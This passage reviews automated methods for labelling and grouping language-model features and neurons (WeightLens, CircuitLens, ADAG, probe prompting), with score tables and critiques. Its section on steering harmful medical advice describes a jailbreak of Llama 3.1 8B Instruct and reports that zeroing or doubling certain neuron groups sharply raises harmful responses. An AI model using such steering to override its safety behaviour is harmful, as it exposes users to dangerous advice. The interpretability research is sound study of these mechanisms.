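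Part of WeightLens's lead in clarity comes from its method, which keeps only tokens that activate the feature on their own. The clarity test asks a language model to write text from the label, and text written from a list of words is likely to contain those words. Purity is low for a similar reason. Features such as L3F9607 also respond to contexts that the single-token test rules out, and these contexts lower the purity of a label that omits them.

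The results also apply mainly to features that are easy to label. WeightLens can be judged only on the features it labels, and Neuronpedia's labels are worse for the features WeightLens cannot label. Matching the baselines on the easier features is still impressive for a method with no explainer and no dataset. Adding the promoted tokens made the labels less clear and had almost no effect on faithfulness.

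### CircuitLens against labels from top examples

The researchers tested CircuitLens in two settings. One sampled the whole range of activation from a dataset of 24 million tokens, and the other used the strongest activations from the 2.3 billion tokens that MaxAct* draws on. The results are again averages over ten layers.

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
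| Small dataset, whole range: inputs only | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Small dataset, whole range: inputs and outputs | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| The same, with WeightLens tokens added | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Large dataset, top activations: inputs only | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Large dataset, top activations: inputs and outputs | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
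| MaxAct* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.04 |

With the large dataset, CircuitLens clearly improved on MaxAct*. The version with inputs and outputs had higher clarity than MaxAct* in every layer, including 0.82 against 0.49 in layer 0 and 0.56 against 0.39 in layer 21. Its responsiveness was higher in every layer but the last. Its purity was higher in some early layers but lower in layers 21, 23 and 25.

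This is the fairest comparison because both methods used the same data. It suggests that knowing which tokens contributed to an activation helps an explainer describe what causes it. CircuitLens also left far fewer features with extremely low clarity, which matters because the average can be high even when many labels are useless.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because CircuitLens also clusters the texts, uses a different prompt and merges several labels into one. It may use more examples too, but that probably explains little of the difference. When Puri and colleagues gave MaxAct* 50 examples instead of 15 for sparse autoencoder features, clarity rose only from 0.57 to 0.60. A useful control would cluster and merge in the same way but show the explainer the full texts.

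With the small dataset, CircuitLens only equalled MaxAct* on clarity and did much worse on responsiveness and purity. Adding WeightLens tokens reduced the difference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that sampling the whole range represents a feature more faithfully, but these scores don't show whether this is true, because the two settings differ in both dataset size and sampling.

Comparing scores between the two tables is also risky. In the CircuitLens experiment, the baselines score lower in six layers but almost exactly the same in layers 4, 10, 15 and 23. This suggests that the two experiments used different features in some layers and the same features in others.

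### Why faithfulness is low

No method scored well on faithfulness. Most of the layer scores were between 0.01 and 0.07, and the highest was 0.15, for WeightLens with promoted tokens in layer 25. In the CircuitLens experiment, adding information about outputs made no real difference, even though it was meant to help describe the feature's effect.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy. A transcoder feature adds to the residual stream as part of one MLP's output, and other features may provide much of the same information. Changing one transcoder feature therefore rarely has much effect on the model's output. Features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream represent everything in the stream at that point, so steering one should have a larger effect.

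Earlier results fit this explanation. Puri and colleagues found faithfulness scores of about 0.17 for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, but about 0.01 for MLP neurons, which also supply only part of one layer's output. For the autoencoder features, labels from the tokens a feature promotes scored 0.29, compared with 0.21 for MaxAct*. So the test can distinguish labels when steering has a large enough effect, but with transcoder features, a low score may reflect the feature more than its label.

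Redundancy remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not measure whether other features compensate when they steer one. They suggest changing groups of features or whole circuits instead. If redundancy is the cause, steering several features with the same role should produce much higher scores than steering any one of them.

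## Labelling components by their role on a chosen set of prompts

WeightLens and CircuitLens label components one at a time, while *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels groups of neurons. The ADAG pipeline, short for "Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs", starts from a set of related prompts, such as 50 questions like the one about Dallas. It finds the neurons that matter on those prompts, groups the ones with similar roles, and writes separate input and output labels for each group. These labels describe what a group does on the chosen prompts and may not apply to other prompts.

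In their earlier study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues grouped the neurons for the Dallas question by hand. ADAG automates the grouping and the labelling, but a person still chooses the prompts and the number of groups.

### Attribution profiles

For each prompt, ADAG adds up the five highest output logits and uses RelP to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the total. The circuit for that prompt consists of the neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the total, so a neuron can be in the circuit for one prompt but not another.

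ADAG then computes an attribution profile for every neuron it kept. The profile has two lists per prompt, one for the neuron's causes and one for its effects:

$$\text{In}_i(v,x) = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial v(x)}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{Out}_j(v,x) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial y_j(x)}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the prompt $x$, $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th input token, and $y_j$ is the logit of the $j$-th candidate output. The first list estimates how much of the activation came from each input token, and the second estimates how much the neuron added to each candidate's logit.

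Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the Dallas question, with 3 coming from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 0 from everything else. These amounts are its input profile. If the logit for "Austin" rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the neuron's contribution to "Austin" is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

Arora and colleagues describe the input profile as the proportion of the activation that comes from each token, but their formula doesn't divide by the activation, so the definition is unclear on this point. The division matters because a neuron in a gated MLP can have a negative activation. Without it, a neuron that "Dallas" drives to −3 has the opposite input profile to one that "Dallas" drives to 3, so ADAG would treat their causes as different even if the two neurons had the same effect on the output.

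The output profile covers only the five most likely tokens. Because RelP holds attention fixed, tokens that only direct the model's attention receive no attribution. Arora and colleagues suggest adding attributions for attention to the profile.

### Distant causes and effects

The argument for using profiles is that a neuron's causes and effects are often far from the token it fires on. Arora and colleagues use the term "locality bias" for the assumption that this token and the tokens the neuron directly promotes are enough to describe the neuron.

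To measure how far away the causes of a neuron's activation are, they chose 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly in each direction, positive and negative. They then calculated the share of the input attribution that fell on the tokens just before the active one. The 8 preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers, and they explained less and less in later layers.

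Effects follow the reverse pattern. For every position in 100 documents, the researchers found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the actual next token. In layer 0, this neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time, but this was less common in later layers. So early neurons tend to have nearby causes and distant effects, and the opposite tends to be true of late neurons.

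This is good evidence against labelling a late neuron from its active token and the few words before it, but weaker evidence against using top-activating examples in general. An explainer usually gets a longer excerpt, which may well contain the cause, though it isn't marked.

The measurements also exclude the special token that marks the beginning of every text. In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to this token. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is an "attention sink", a known tendency of attention heads to put weight on the first token when no other token is useful. Excluding the token is reasonable because it appears in every text and so can't distinguish one input from another. But without it, a late neuron's input profile accounts for less than half of the neuron's total attribution.

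### Grouping neurons with similar profiles

ADAG compares two neurons separately on each prompt where both are in the circuit. It calculates the cosine similarity of their input profiles, $p$, and of their output profiles, $q$. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. ADAG sets negative values to zero, which gives $p^+$ and $q^+$, and takes the harmonic mean:

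$$s = \frac{2\,p^+ q^+}{p^+ + q^+}$$

The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. Three invented pairs of neurons show how this differs from a plain mean:

| Input similarity | Output similarity | Plain mean | ADAG's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third pair might be two neurons that both respond to "Dallas", one of which mostly promotes "Austin" while the other mostly suppresses it. A plain mean would still give them a fairly high similarity score because their causes match closely. If they ended up in one group, their effects would partly cancel when someone steered the group, and no single output label would fit both. ADAG gives the pair a score of 0, which removes the direct link between them.

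The final similarity is the average score over the prompts where both neurons are in the circuit. If two neurons appear together on only one of the 50 questions, their similarity is their score on that question. Neurons that never appear together get a similarity of 0, even if one plays the same role for Dallas as the other does for Los Angeles. This may be why many of ADAG's groups are about a single state.

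To form the groups, ADAG uses spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network with similarities as the strengths of the links. If $S$ is the matrix of similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's total similarity to the others, the method computes the normalised graph Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a position, with strongly linked neurons close together, and k-means then groups the neurons by position. Dividing by the totals makes the method less likely to split off a few weakly linked neurons and leave all the others in one group.

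#### Which choices matter

Arora and colleagues tested the design on the capitals questions with 16 and 64 groups, using three measures. Imbalance is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, is higher when neurons are more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. The last measure is the percentage of within-group neuron pairs whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate token. Each cell gives the result for 16 groups, then 64.

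| Method | Imbalance (lower is better) | Silhouette (higher is better) | Opposite pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean (ADAG) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Plain mean, negatives set to 0 | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Plain mean, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.47 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.2% / 1.5% |
| **Unnormalised Laplacian** | | | |
| Harmonic mean | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
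| Plain mean, negatives set to 0 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| Plain mean, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.1% / 2.0% |
| **All profiles joined into one list** | | | |
| K-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward clustering | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

ADAG's version had the fewest opposite pairs with 64 groups and tied for the fewest with 16, while keeping the groups fairly even in size. But the harmonic mean explains only a small part of this, because both versions of the plain mean also had at most 1.5% opposite pairs with the normalised Laplacian. With the unnormalised Laplacian and 64 groups, the harmonic mean did worse than either plain mean, with 11.7% opposite pairs, probably because one group became so large that it contained neurons of every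 kind. Two neurons with a score of 0 have no direct link, but they can still end up in the same group through their links to other neurons.

The silhouette scores are low for every method, so the groups overlap a good deal. The measure of opposite pairs is lenient, since two neurons that disagree on four of five candidates don't count as opposite. All three measures use either the sizes of the groups or the same profiles that ADAG used to form them, so they can't show whether the neurons in a group work together in the model.

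### Writing and scoring the labels

ADAG averages the profiles of the neurons in each group and labels the two halves separately.

For the input label, the explainer receives the prompts with the most important tokens highlighted. Top-activating examples have the same format, but here the highlights mark the tokens that caused the activation instead of the tokens where it occurred. ADAG can therefore reuse an explainer and a simulator that Transluce had trained for ordinary neuron labels, both based on Llama 8B.

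For the output label, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives each prompt with its candidate tokens and the group's contribution to each token, rescaled to a whole number from −10 to 10. The candidates include tokens that the model didn't output, which no excerpt from a dataset would contain. For example, the explainer's input shows when a group promotes "Texas" on a question that the model answers with "Austin".

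The pipeline generates several candidate labels of each kind. A simulator uses each candidate to predict the profile, and ADAG keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the true values. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two labels into a name of one to three words, written as "not[…]" for groups that suppress something.

#### People and models on the same groups

Arora and colleagues used the simulator to score labels for eight groups of neurons that people had put together for the Dallas question. An expert annotator and the explainer each wrote a set of labels from the same information.

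| Group | Input label, model | Input label, human | Output label, model | Output label, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
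| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

On input labels, the annotator and the explainer did about equally well, with four wins each. On output labels, the explainer won seven times and tied once.

The comparison favours the explainer, though. It wrote 20 labels for each group and ADAG kept the one with the highest score, while the annotator's labels were not selected this way. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 20 substantially raised the explainer's scores for input labels, so selection may also explain some of the difference in output labels. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and simulated the output labels, and it may be better at interpreting its own phrasing than a person's. With only one annotator, the comparison can't show how much the human scores would vary.

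High scores are also easier to get here than on new text, because the simulator is tested on the same prompts that the explainer saw. An output label that lists the right states and capitals can score well without describing any general rule. The groups are favourable cases as well, since the researchers had originally chosen the neurons partly because their labels made sense. (The earlier study lists only six groups. "Location" and "say a location" are not among them, and *ADAG* doesn't explain where they came from.)

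Labels for the automatic groups are less tidy. One input label for the capitals questions begins with the nonsense word "mustacheardownloader", and another gives "ujson", the name of a programming library, as an example of a state. The output labels are much more readable. This fits the scores above and may also be partly because a larger model wrote them.

### Removing groups on the capitals questions

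Arora and colleagues ran the full pipeline on the capitals questions with 64 groups. They then set the neurons in one group at a time to zero and recorded the five most likely answers.

On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing the group "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Both results fit the labels. Without the first group, the model names the state instead of its capital, and without the second, it identifies the state less reliably.

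Removing the first group had the same effect on two other questions, producing "California" instead of "Sacramento" on one and raising "Georgia" to 96.5% on the other. Golimblevskaia and colleagues had suggested steering groups because single transcoder features had so little effect, and these results show that a well-chosen group of neurons can have a large effect. They don't show that grouping was necessary, because steering one "say a capital" neuron could also change the top answer on most of the questions.

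Removing 22 of the 25 groups tested on the Dallas question made little difference, leaving the probability of "Austin" between 94.1% and 98.4% in each case. Eleven of the 25 have "not[…]" names, so removing them might be expected to make the correct answer more likely. Removal did so for five, had no effect for three, and made the answer slightly less likely for the other three. Only removing "not[southern capitals]" raised the probability by more than half a percentage point, to 98.4%. The probability was already close to its maximum, so the Dallas question is a poor test of suppression.

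The question about a city in Georgia is a better test because the model usually gets it wrong. The results don't include its normal probabilities for this question, but four of the removals left "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%, which is probably close to normal. Removing a group called "state name bias" reversed the order, as the name implies, with "Atlanta" at 43.6% and "Georgia" at 34.0%. But on the Los Angeles question, removing the same group lowered "Sacramento" to 74.2%, compared with about 93% for most other removals, and mainly raised the probability of "Los".

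The Georgia question also shows that a short name can omit important information from the full label. Removing the group named "not[southern capitals]" lowered "Atlanta" to 26.6% and raised "Georgia" to 72.3%, although removal should have helped "Atlanta" if the name were a complete description. The group's full output label explains why, because it lists state names, including Georgia, among the tokens the group suppresses. Removing the group probably reduced the suppression of both answers and helped the wrong one, "Georgia", more.

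#### A larger model and a different task

Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model. Removing the "Sacramento S-capitals" group reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. They describe the group as a broad one for capitals, which fits the result, but someone who read only its name would have no reason to expect it to affect "Austin".

The labels were harder to confirm on two-digit addition. The researchers traced 10,000 sums in about six hours on four GPUs and divided the neurons into 256 groups. For $18 + 24$, neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer. Zeroing the "sums near 42" group left the correct answer's probability at 93.8%, about the same as zeroing most other groups, and doubling it lowered the probability to 89.1%. The group is also active when the sum is near 140, so its label is incomplete. The model may combine many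 weak methods of addition, in which case a group could do what its label says without being necessary for the correct answer. Zeroing several related groups at once would test this.

### Steering harmful medical advice

The last experiment applies ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its training discourages. This one sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. The researchers traced about 150 variants of the prompt, some of which work much better than others, and sorted the components into 20 groups. They then set each group to zero or doubled it on the original prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 50 responses in each condition.

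Without steering, 28% of responses were harmful. The table shows some of the results, with standard errors of up to 6 points. The last column shows the correlation across variants between the group's attribution and how often the variant worked.

| Group | Name | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | −0.70 |
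| C9 | ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% | +0.71 |
| C16 | urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | −0.41 |
| C8 | medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | −0.57 |
| C1 | unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | +0.24 |
| C10 | safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% | +0.56 |
| C5 | advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% | +0.74 |

C3 is the clearest success. Its name suggests that it steers the model towards safe answers, and removing it made harmful answers far more common, though it also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. The correlation across variants is also consistent with the name. C9 has an equally large effect in the other direction, but its name gives almost no hint of this.

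Several other names suggest the opposite of the measured effect. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, though the name suggests it would become more common. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice, and doubling "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled it, though both names suggest the rate would fall. The correlations don't reliably predict a group's effect either. C5 has the highest correlation of any group, yet setting it to zero and doubling it had almost the same result.

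One likely reason is that the output labels describe only the start of the response. ADAG traced the circuit from the last token before the model began to answer, so each profile covers only the five most likely first tokens, but whether the advice is harmful depends on everything that follows. A group that promotes a cautious opening word might have a different effect later, especially since the researchers steered it at every token.

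The experiment also doesn't control for the effect of disturbing the model in general. For 10 of the 20 groups, harmful responses became more common both when the researchers removed the group and when they doubled it. The unsteered rate may have been low by chance, since it comes from only 50 responses, or almost any disturbance may make harmful responses more likely. Steering random groups of the same size would help separate these explanations. The effects of C3 and C9 are probably too large for either explanation, but either could account for many of the smaller effects.

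#### Two names for one group

C16 is named "urgent medication reminders" in both results tables but "medical pronouns" in the discussion. The two names clearly refer to the same group, because the discussion also reports that removing it prevented harmful responses. The second name is most likely left over from another run of the model that writes the short names. The same seems to have happened with the capitals groups, where one group is "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another.

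The name given to C16 doesn't affect the steering results, but it might affect how a reader interprets them. Arora and colleagues suggest a third description, that C16 supports following instructions in general. This would explain why the model stopped giving harmful advice without C16, a result that neither short name would lead anyone to expect.

### The missing comparison with top-activating examples

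Arora and colleagues argue that profiles are more informative than top-activating examples, but neither the main text nor the appendices of *ADAG* directly compare labels based on each. The distance measurements show that profiles contain information that the active token often lacks. The label scores compare a person with a model when both have the profiles. Neither result shows how much the profiles improve the labels.

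In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) come close to such a test. They used ADAG's code to build neuron graphs for similar questions about capitals, then labelled the neurons mainly from top-activating examples. But they didn't compare their labels or groups with ADAG's. A direct test would keep ADAG's groups fixed and label them twice, once from profiles and once from top-activating examples. A judge would then use each set of labels to predict the effect of removing a group on questions that neither explainer had seen.

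## Grouping components and naming the groups

ADAG forms its groups by clustering attributions, but people made the first supernodes by hand. People who group by hand look at each feature's examples, the tokens it promotes and its connections. They often work backwards from the output, as Patel and colleagues note. In 15 annotated graphs that come with circuit-tracer, people grouped an average of 34 features per graph into about seven supernodes and left hundreds of others ungrouped.

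Annotators also ignore a feature's meanings that are irrelevant to the prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, point out that Lindsey and colleagues grouped some polysemantic features into supernodes based on only one of their meanings. For example, a feature that fires on "capital" in texts about both cities and finance could belong to a "capital" supernode on the Dallas prompt, although that name would be an incomplete description of the feature on other prompts.

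### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo automate this judgement by checking how each feature responds to a few related prompts, called probes. Their paper follows up the forum post on probe prompting, which had not yet tested its labels by steering. A language model helps to write the probes, but fixed rules do all the grouping and naming:

1. Build an attribution graph for the original prompt, called the seed, and keep the features that account for 95% of the influence.
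2. Ask a language model to list the main concepts in the seed and write four or five probes about them with a similar structure, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Run every probe and record each feature's activation on each token. The token with the highest activation is the feature's peak.
4. Give the feature a role based on its peaks, using the first rule in the table below that applies.
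5. Name the feature, and merge features with the same role and name into a supernode.

| Role | Rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one token only, in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Say X | Peaks on function words in at least 90% of the probes where it is active, responds much less to content words, and is in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the prompt, with no sharp peak | (capital) related |
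| Concept | Peaks on content words at least half the time, shows no strong preference for function words, or is in layers 0 to 3 | Hopper |

The method uses a fixed list of 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of". A "say X" feature peaks on one of these words, so the method searches up to seven tokens away for a content word to use as the name, looking forwards from "is" or "the" and backwards from "of". Birardi and Paulo describe "say X" features as belonging to the later half of the network, but layer 7 is about a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

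The exact thresholds seem to matter little, since moving any of the main ones by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The four roles are a simplification, though, because standard clustering methods found 8 to 13 groups in the same measurements. The word list also ties the method to English, and an early attempt on a French prompt gave incoherent results.

#### What feature 74108 responds to

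Feature 74108, the forum post's "Say (Capital)" example, peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, with an activation of 3.6. Judging by that prompt alone, the feature might only detect the word "is".

The probes rule this out. In three of the five, "is" comes before something other than a capital, as in "A state in the United States is Texas", and the feature shows no visible activation. It reaches 26.3 on "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin". In a longer probe, it reaches 20.9 on "the" before "seat of government" and about 63 on "the" before "capital city". The feature is named for its strongest peak, which is on a function word directly before "capital".

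Birardi and Paulo write that the feature's peaks all come immediately before "capital", but some come before "Austin" or "seat". The feature seems to be active when a capital city, or a term for one, is about to appear. The probes can't show whether it promotes the word "capital", the names of capitals, or both.

#### One feature, two names

The same feature can get different names in different graphs. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, whose answer is Sacramento. Of the features in both graphs, 119 stayed in the same supernode and 29 changed. Fifteen of those changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)".

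The researchers consider these changes appropriate because the features now point to the new answer. But a feature's decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so its direct effect can't be to promote Austin in one graph and Sacramento in the other. More likely, these features promote capitals in general, or act through later components, while other features determine which city the model outputs. "Say (Austin)" would then describe what comes next in the text rather than what the feature contributes. Neuronpedia's label "say 8" has the same weakness.

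Across all pairs of state graphs, 76.6% of shared features kept their supernode, 16.2% changed in this way, and 7.3% moved to one with an unrelated meaning. For prompts about books, 39.7% moved to an unrelated supernode, though difficulty matching the names of literary characters may explain part of this.

### Swapping one answer for another

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model give one prompt's answer to another prompt. They used four kinds of question, each with three fields: an input, an intermediate step and an answer. In one kind, these are a city, its state and that state's capital. The other three ask who wrote the book in which a character appears, who founded the company that makes a product, and what the first name of a painting's artist is.

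Suppose the original prompt is about Oakland and the target is Dallas. The researchers run the Oakland prompt, multiply the features in its groups by −2, and add features from the Dallas groups at 20 times their normal strength. They leave attention free to change. The swap succeeds if "Austin" appears in the next ten tokens.

They also ran two controls. In one, they replaced the grouped features with the same number of random features from the same layers, excluding any in a relevant group. In the other, they ignored the groups and took the most influential features in each graph until their total influence matched that of the grouped features.

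| Questions | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups did far better on everything except paintings. The researchers ran the influence-matched control on only 56 of the painting pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those, and the difference from the control could easily be chance. For products, the published counts fit 90 pairs rather than 132, and the labelled groups succeeded on 50% of those 90.

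#### How much depends on choosing the best result

The success rates for labelled groups are best-case figures. For each pair, the researchers tried all seven combinations of the three fields, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and kept the best result. The next table shows how the rate rises with each choice. The second column of results uses the combination of fields that worked best overall for each kind of question.

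| Questions | All fields, default strength | Best fields overall | Best fields for each pair | Best fields and strength for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 31.4% | 43.6% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| Books | 6.7% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Products | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% |

The controls involved fewer attempts. For each pair, the random control used the best of three sets, while the influence-matched control used only one. Both included a search over strengths, but neither included a choice among seven combinations of fields.

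At default settings, with no choice of fields or strength, the labelled groups still did better than random sets. Single random sets succeeded on 4.6% of state pairs, 0.5% of product pairs and none of the others. The 4.6% is odd because the headline rate for random sets, which uses the best of three, is only 0.7%, and choosing the best of three can't lower the rate. Birardi and Paulo give 0.2% for the default elsewhere, so they may have scored the two results differently. Even 4.6% is far below the 31.4% for labelled groups.

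For books, amplifying the book and author groups worked on 66.7% of pairs, but adding the character group cut this to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the input groups represent what the model has read, while the other two represent what it should produce. A group with an accurate name can therefore still be the wrong one to steer.

#### Failures and near misses

At default settings, random features removed the original answer on 74% to 88% of pairs, depending on the kind of question. They did so more often than the labelled groups in three of the four kinds. A large enough disturbance can stop the model from outputting "Sacramento", but getting it to output "Austin" requires the right features.

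Some failures show that a group's name was too broad or slightly wrong. When the researchers tried to change a question about Windows into one about Oculus, amplifying the company group made the model output "Rift", the company's headset, instead of the founder's name. The features represented the product more than the company. In a swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model output Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, so the "Kansas" features probably represent the state's cities in general.

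Other failures depended more on strength. At 20 times normal strength, some swaps made the model start its output with a fragment of code. The searches usually succeeded at about 2.4 or 6.9 times normal strength.

The test can also be too generous. It accepts part of a name anywhere in the continuation, so "Harper" counts for Harper Lee. In one successful swap between paintings, "Claude" reached a probability of only about 6%, and the original painter's name remained more likely. (Even a clear success may not confirm a group's name, a question for the next section.)

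### Automatic and human groups for Dallas

A public version of the Dallas graph has hand-made groups, which allows a direct comparison with human work. Its annotator put 21 features into five supernodes, while probe prompting put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight.

The automatic groups cover more of the graph than the human groups. About 53% of the influence from the input tokens to the output passes through the automatic groups, compared with 30% for the human groups. The difference is modest given that the automatic groups have more than 20 times as many features.

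For the swap test, Birardi and Paulo kept Dallas as the target and used each of the other 49 states as the source. They counted a state as a success if any combination of fields made the model answer "Austin".

| Features amplified | Successful states, out of 49 | Success rate over all combinations | Average features amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 30.1% | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 26.2% | 4.0 |
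| 100 most influential features | 6 | 12.2% | 100 |
| Human-chosen features with shuffled labels | 0 | 0.0% | 3.4 |

The automatic and human groups did about equally well, but the human groups needed only four features on average. This suggests that many features in the automatic groups add little to the swap. The automatic groups still save a lot of work, since processing one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU.

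The last row contains the features the annotator chose, not random ones, although Birardi and Paulo call it a random control in their main text. The group labels are shuffled so that each field gets the wrong features. The result of zero therefore shows that the assignment of features to groups matters, even when the features themselves are relevant.

An earlier version of the influence control supports the same conclusion. The researchers took the 200 most influential features, sorted them into fields using the automatic labels, and tried each combination. This worked for 82% of the states. Amplifying all 200 together without using the labels worked for only 2%. The labels helped pick out the useful features, though part of the difference may come from trying seven times per state instead of once.

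The comparison with human groups covers only the features that the researchers amplified. The other 49 graphs have no human groups, so the suppressed features in every row came from the automatic groups. The comparison also covers only one target, and a difference of two states is too small to show which method is better.

### Grouping from written descriptions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* takes a simpler approach. Patel and colleagues have GPT-5 mini describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B with transcoders that each write to a single layer.

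GPT-5 mini describes a feature from five top-activating examples and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It also receives the prompt, but only to help with ambiguous cases. Its description may use "say X" only if the evidence is consistent. One description from the Dallas graph is "say capital city", for a feature that fires on words such as "in" and "from" before place names.

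The grouping has three stages. At each one, GPT-5 mini also sees the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens.

1. **Form groups.** GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups. It can leave features out.
2. **Add the rest.** It reads the remaining descriptions in batches of 50 and assigns each feature to an existing group, a new group or none.
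3. **Refine.** It merges groups that play the same role, moves misplaced features, rewrites unclear names and removes groups that have nothing to do with the prompt.

The instructions call for separate groups for "say Texas" and "Texas". They also call for a separate group for features with the wrong meaning for the prompt. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph has the description "capital (economics)" because most of its examples are about finance. A human annotator might keep such a feature for its relevant meaning, but the instructions put it in its own group with a name such as "capital (general)".

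The method costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

#### Scores against human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with the human ones in the 15 annotated graphs. They first had a language model describe every group from the descriptions of its features. They did not use the names that people had chosen, so the scores compare only the groupings.

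They then ran two tests. In feature detection, a judge reads the group's description and picks the one feature, out of ten, that belongs to the group. In text detection, the judge picks the five excerpts, out of ten, that activate the group's features. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
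| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The rows for the top 50 and top 100 features are the fairest comparison because their groups are closest in size to the human ones. On text detection, these groups score about the same as the human groups. The human groups did slightly better than the full automatic version when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 0.6 points) or Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 1.1 points).

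The large advantage on feature detection is less impressive. GPT-5 mini formed the automatic groups by comparing descriptions, and the test is whether a description matches its group. People also used the graph, so they may have grouped features by a shared effect even when their descriptions looked different, which would lower their score on this test. The score for all features is probably also higher because the method has already grouped most of the relevant features, so the remaining wrong options are less plausible.

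#### Capitals and addition

Patel and colleagues also checked whether the method could find the intermediate step in 100 questions about capitals, half about US states and half about other countries. It produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 of them. In two of the remaining three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method missed, and in the third, the graph had no such feature.

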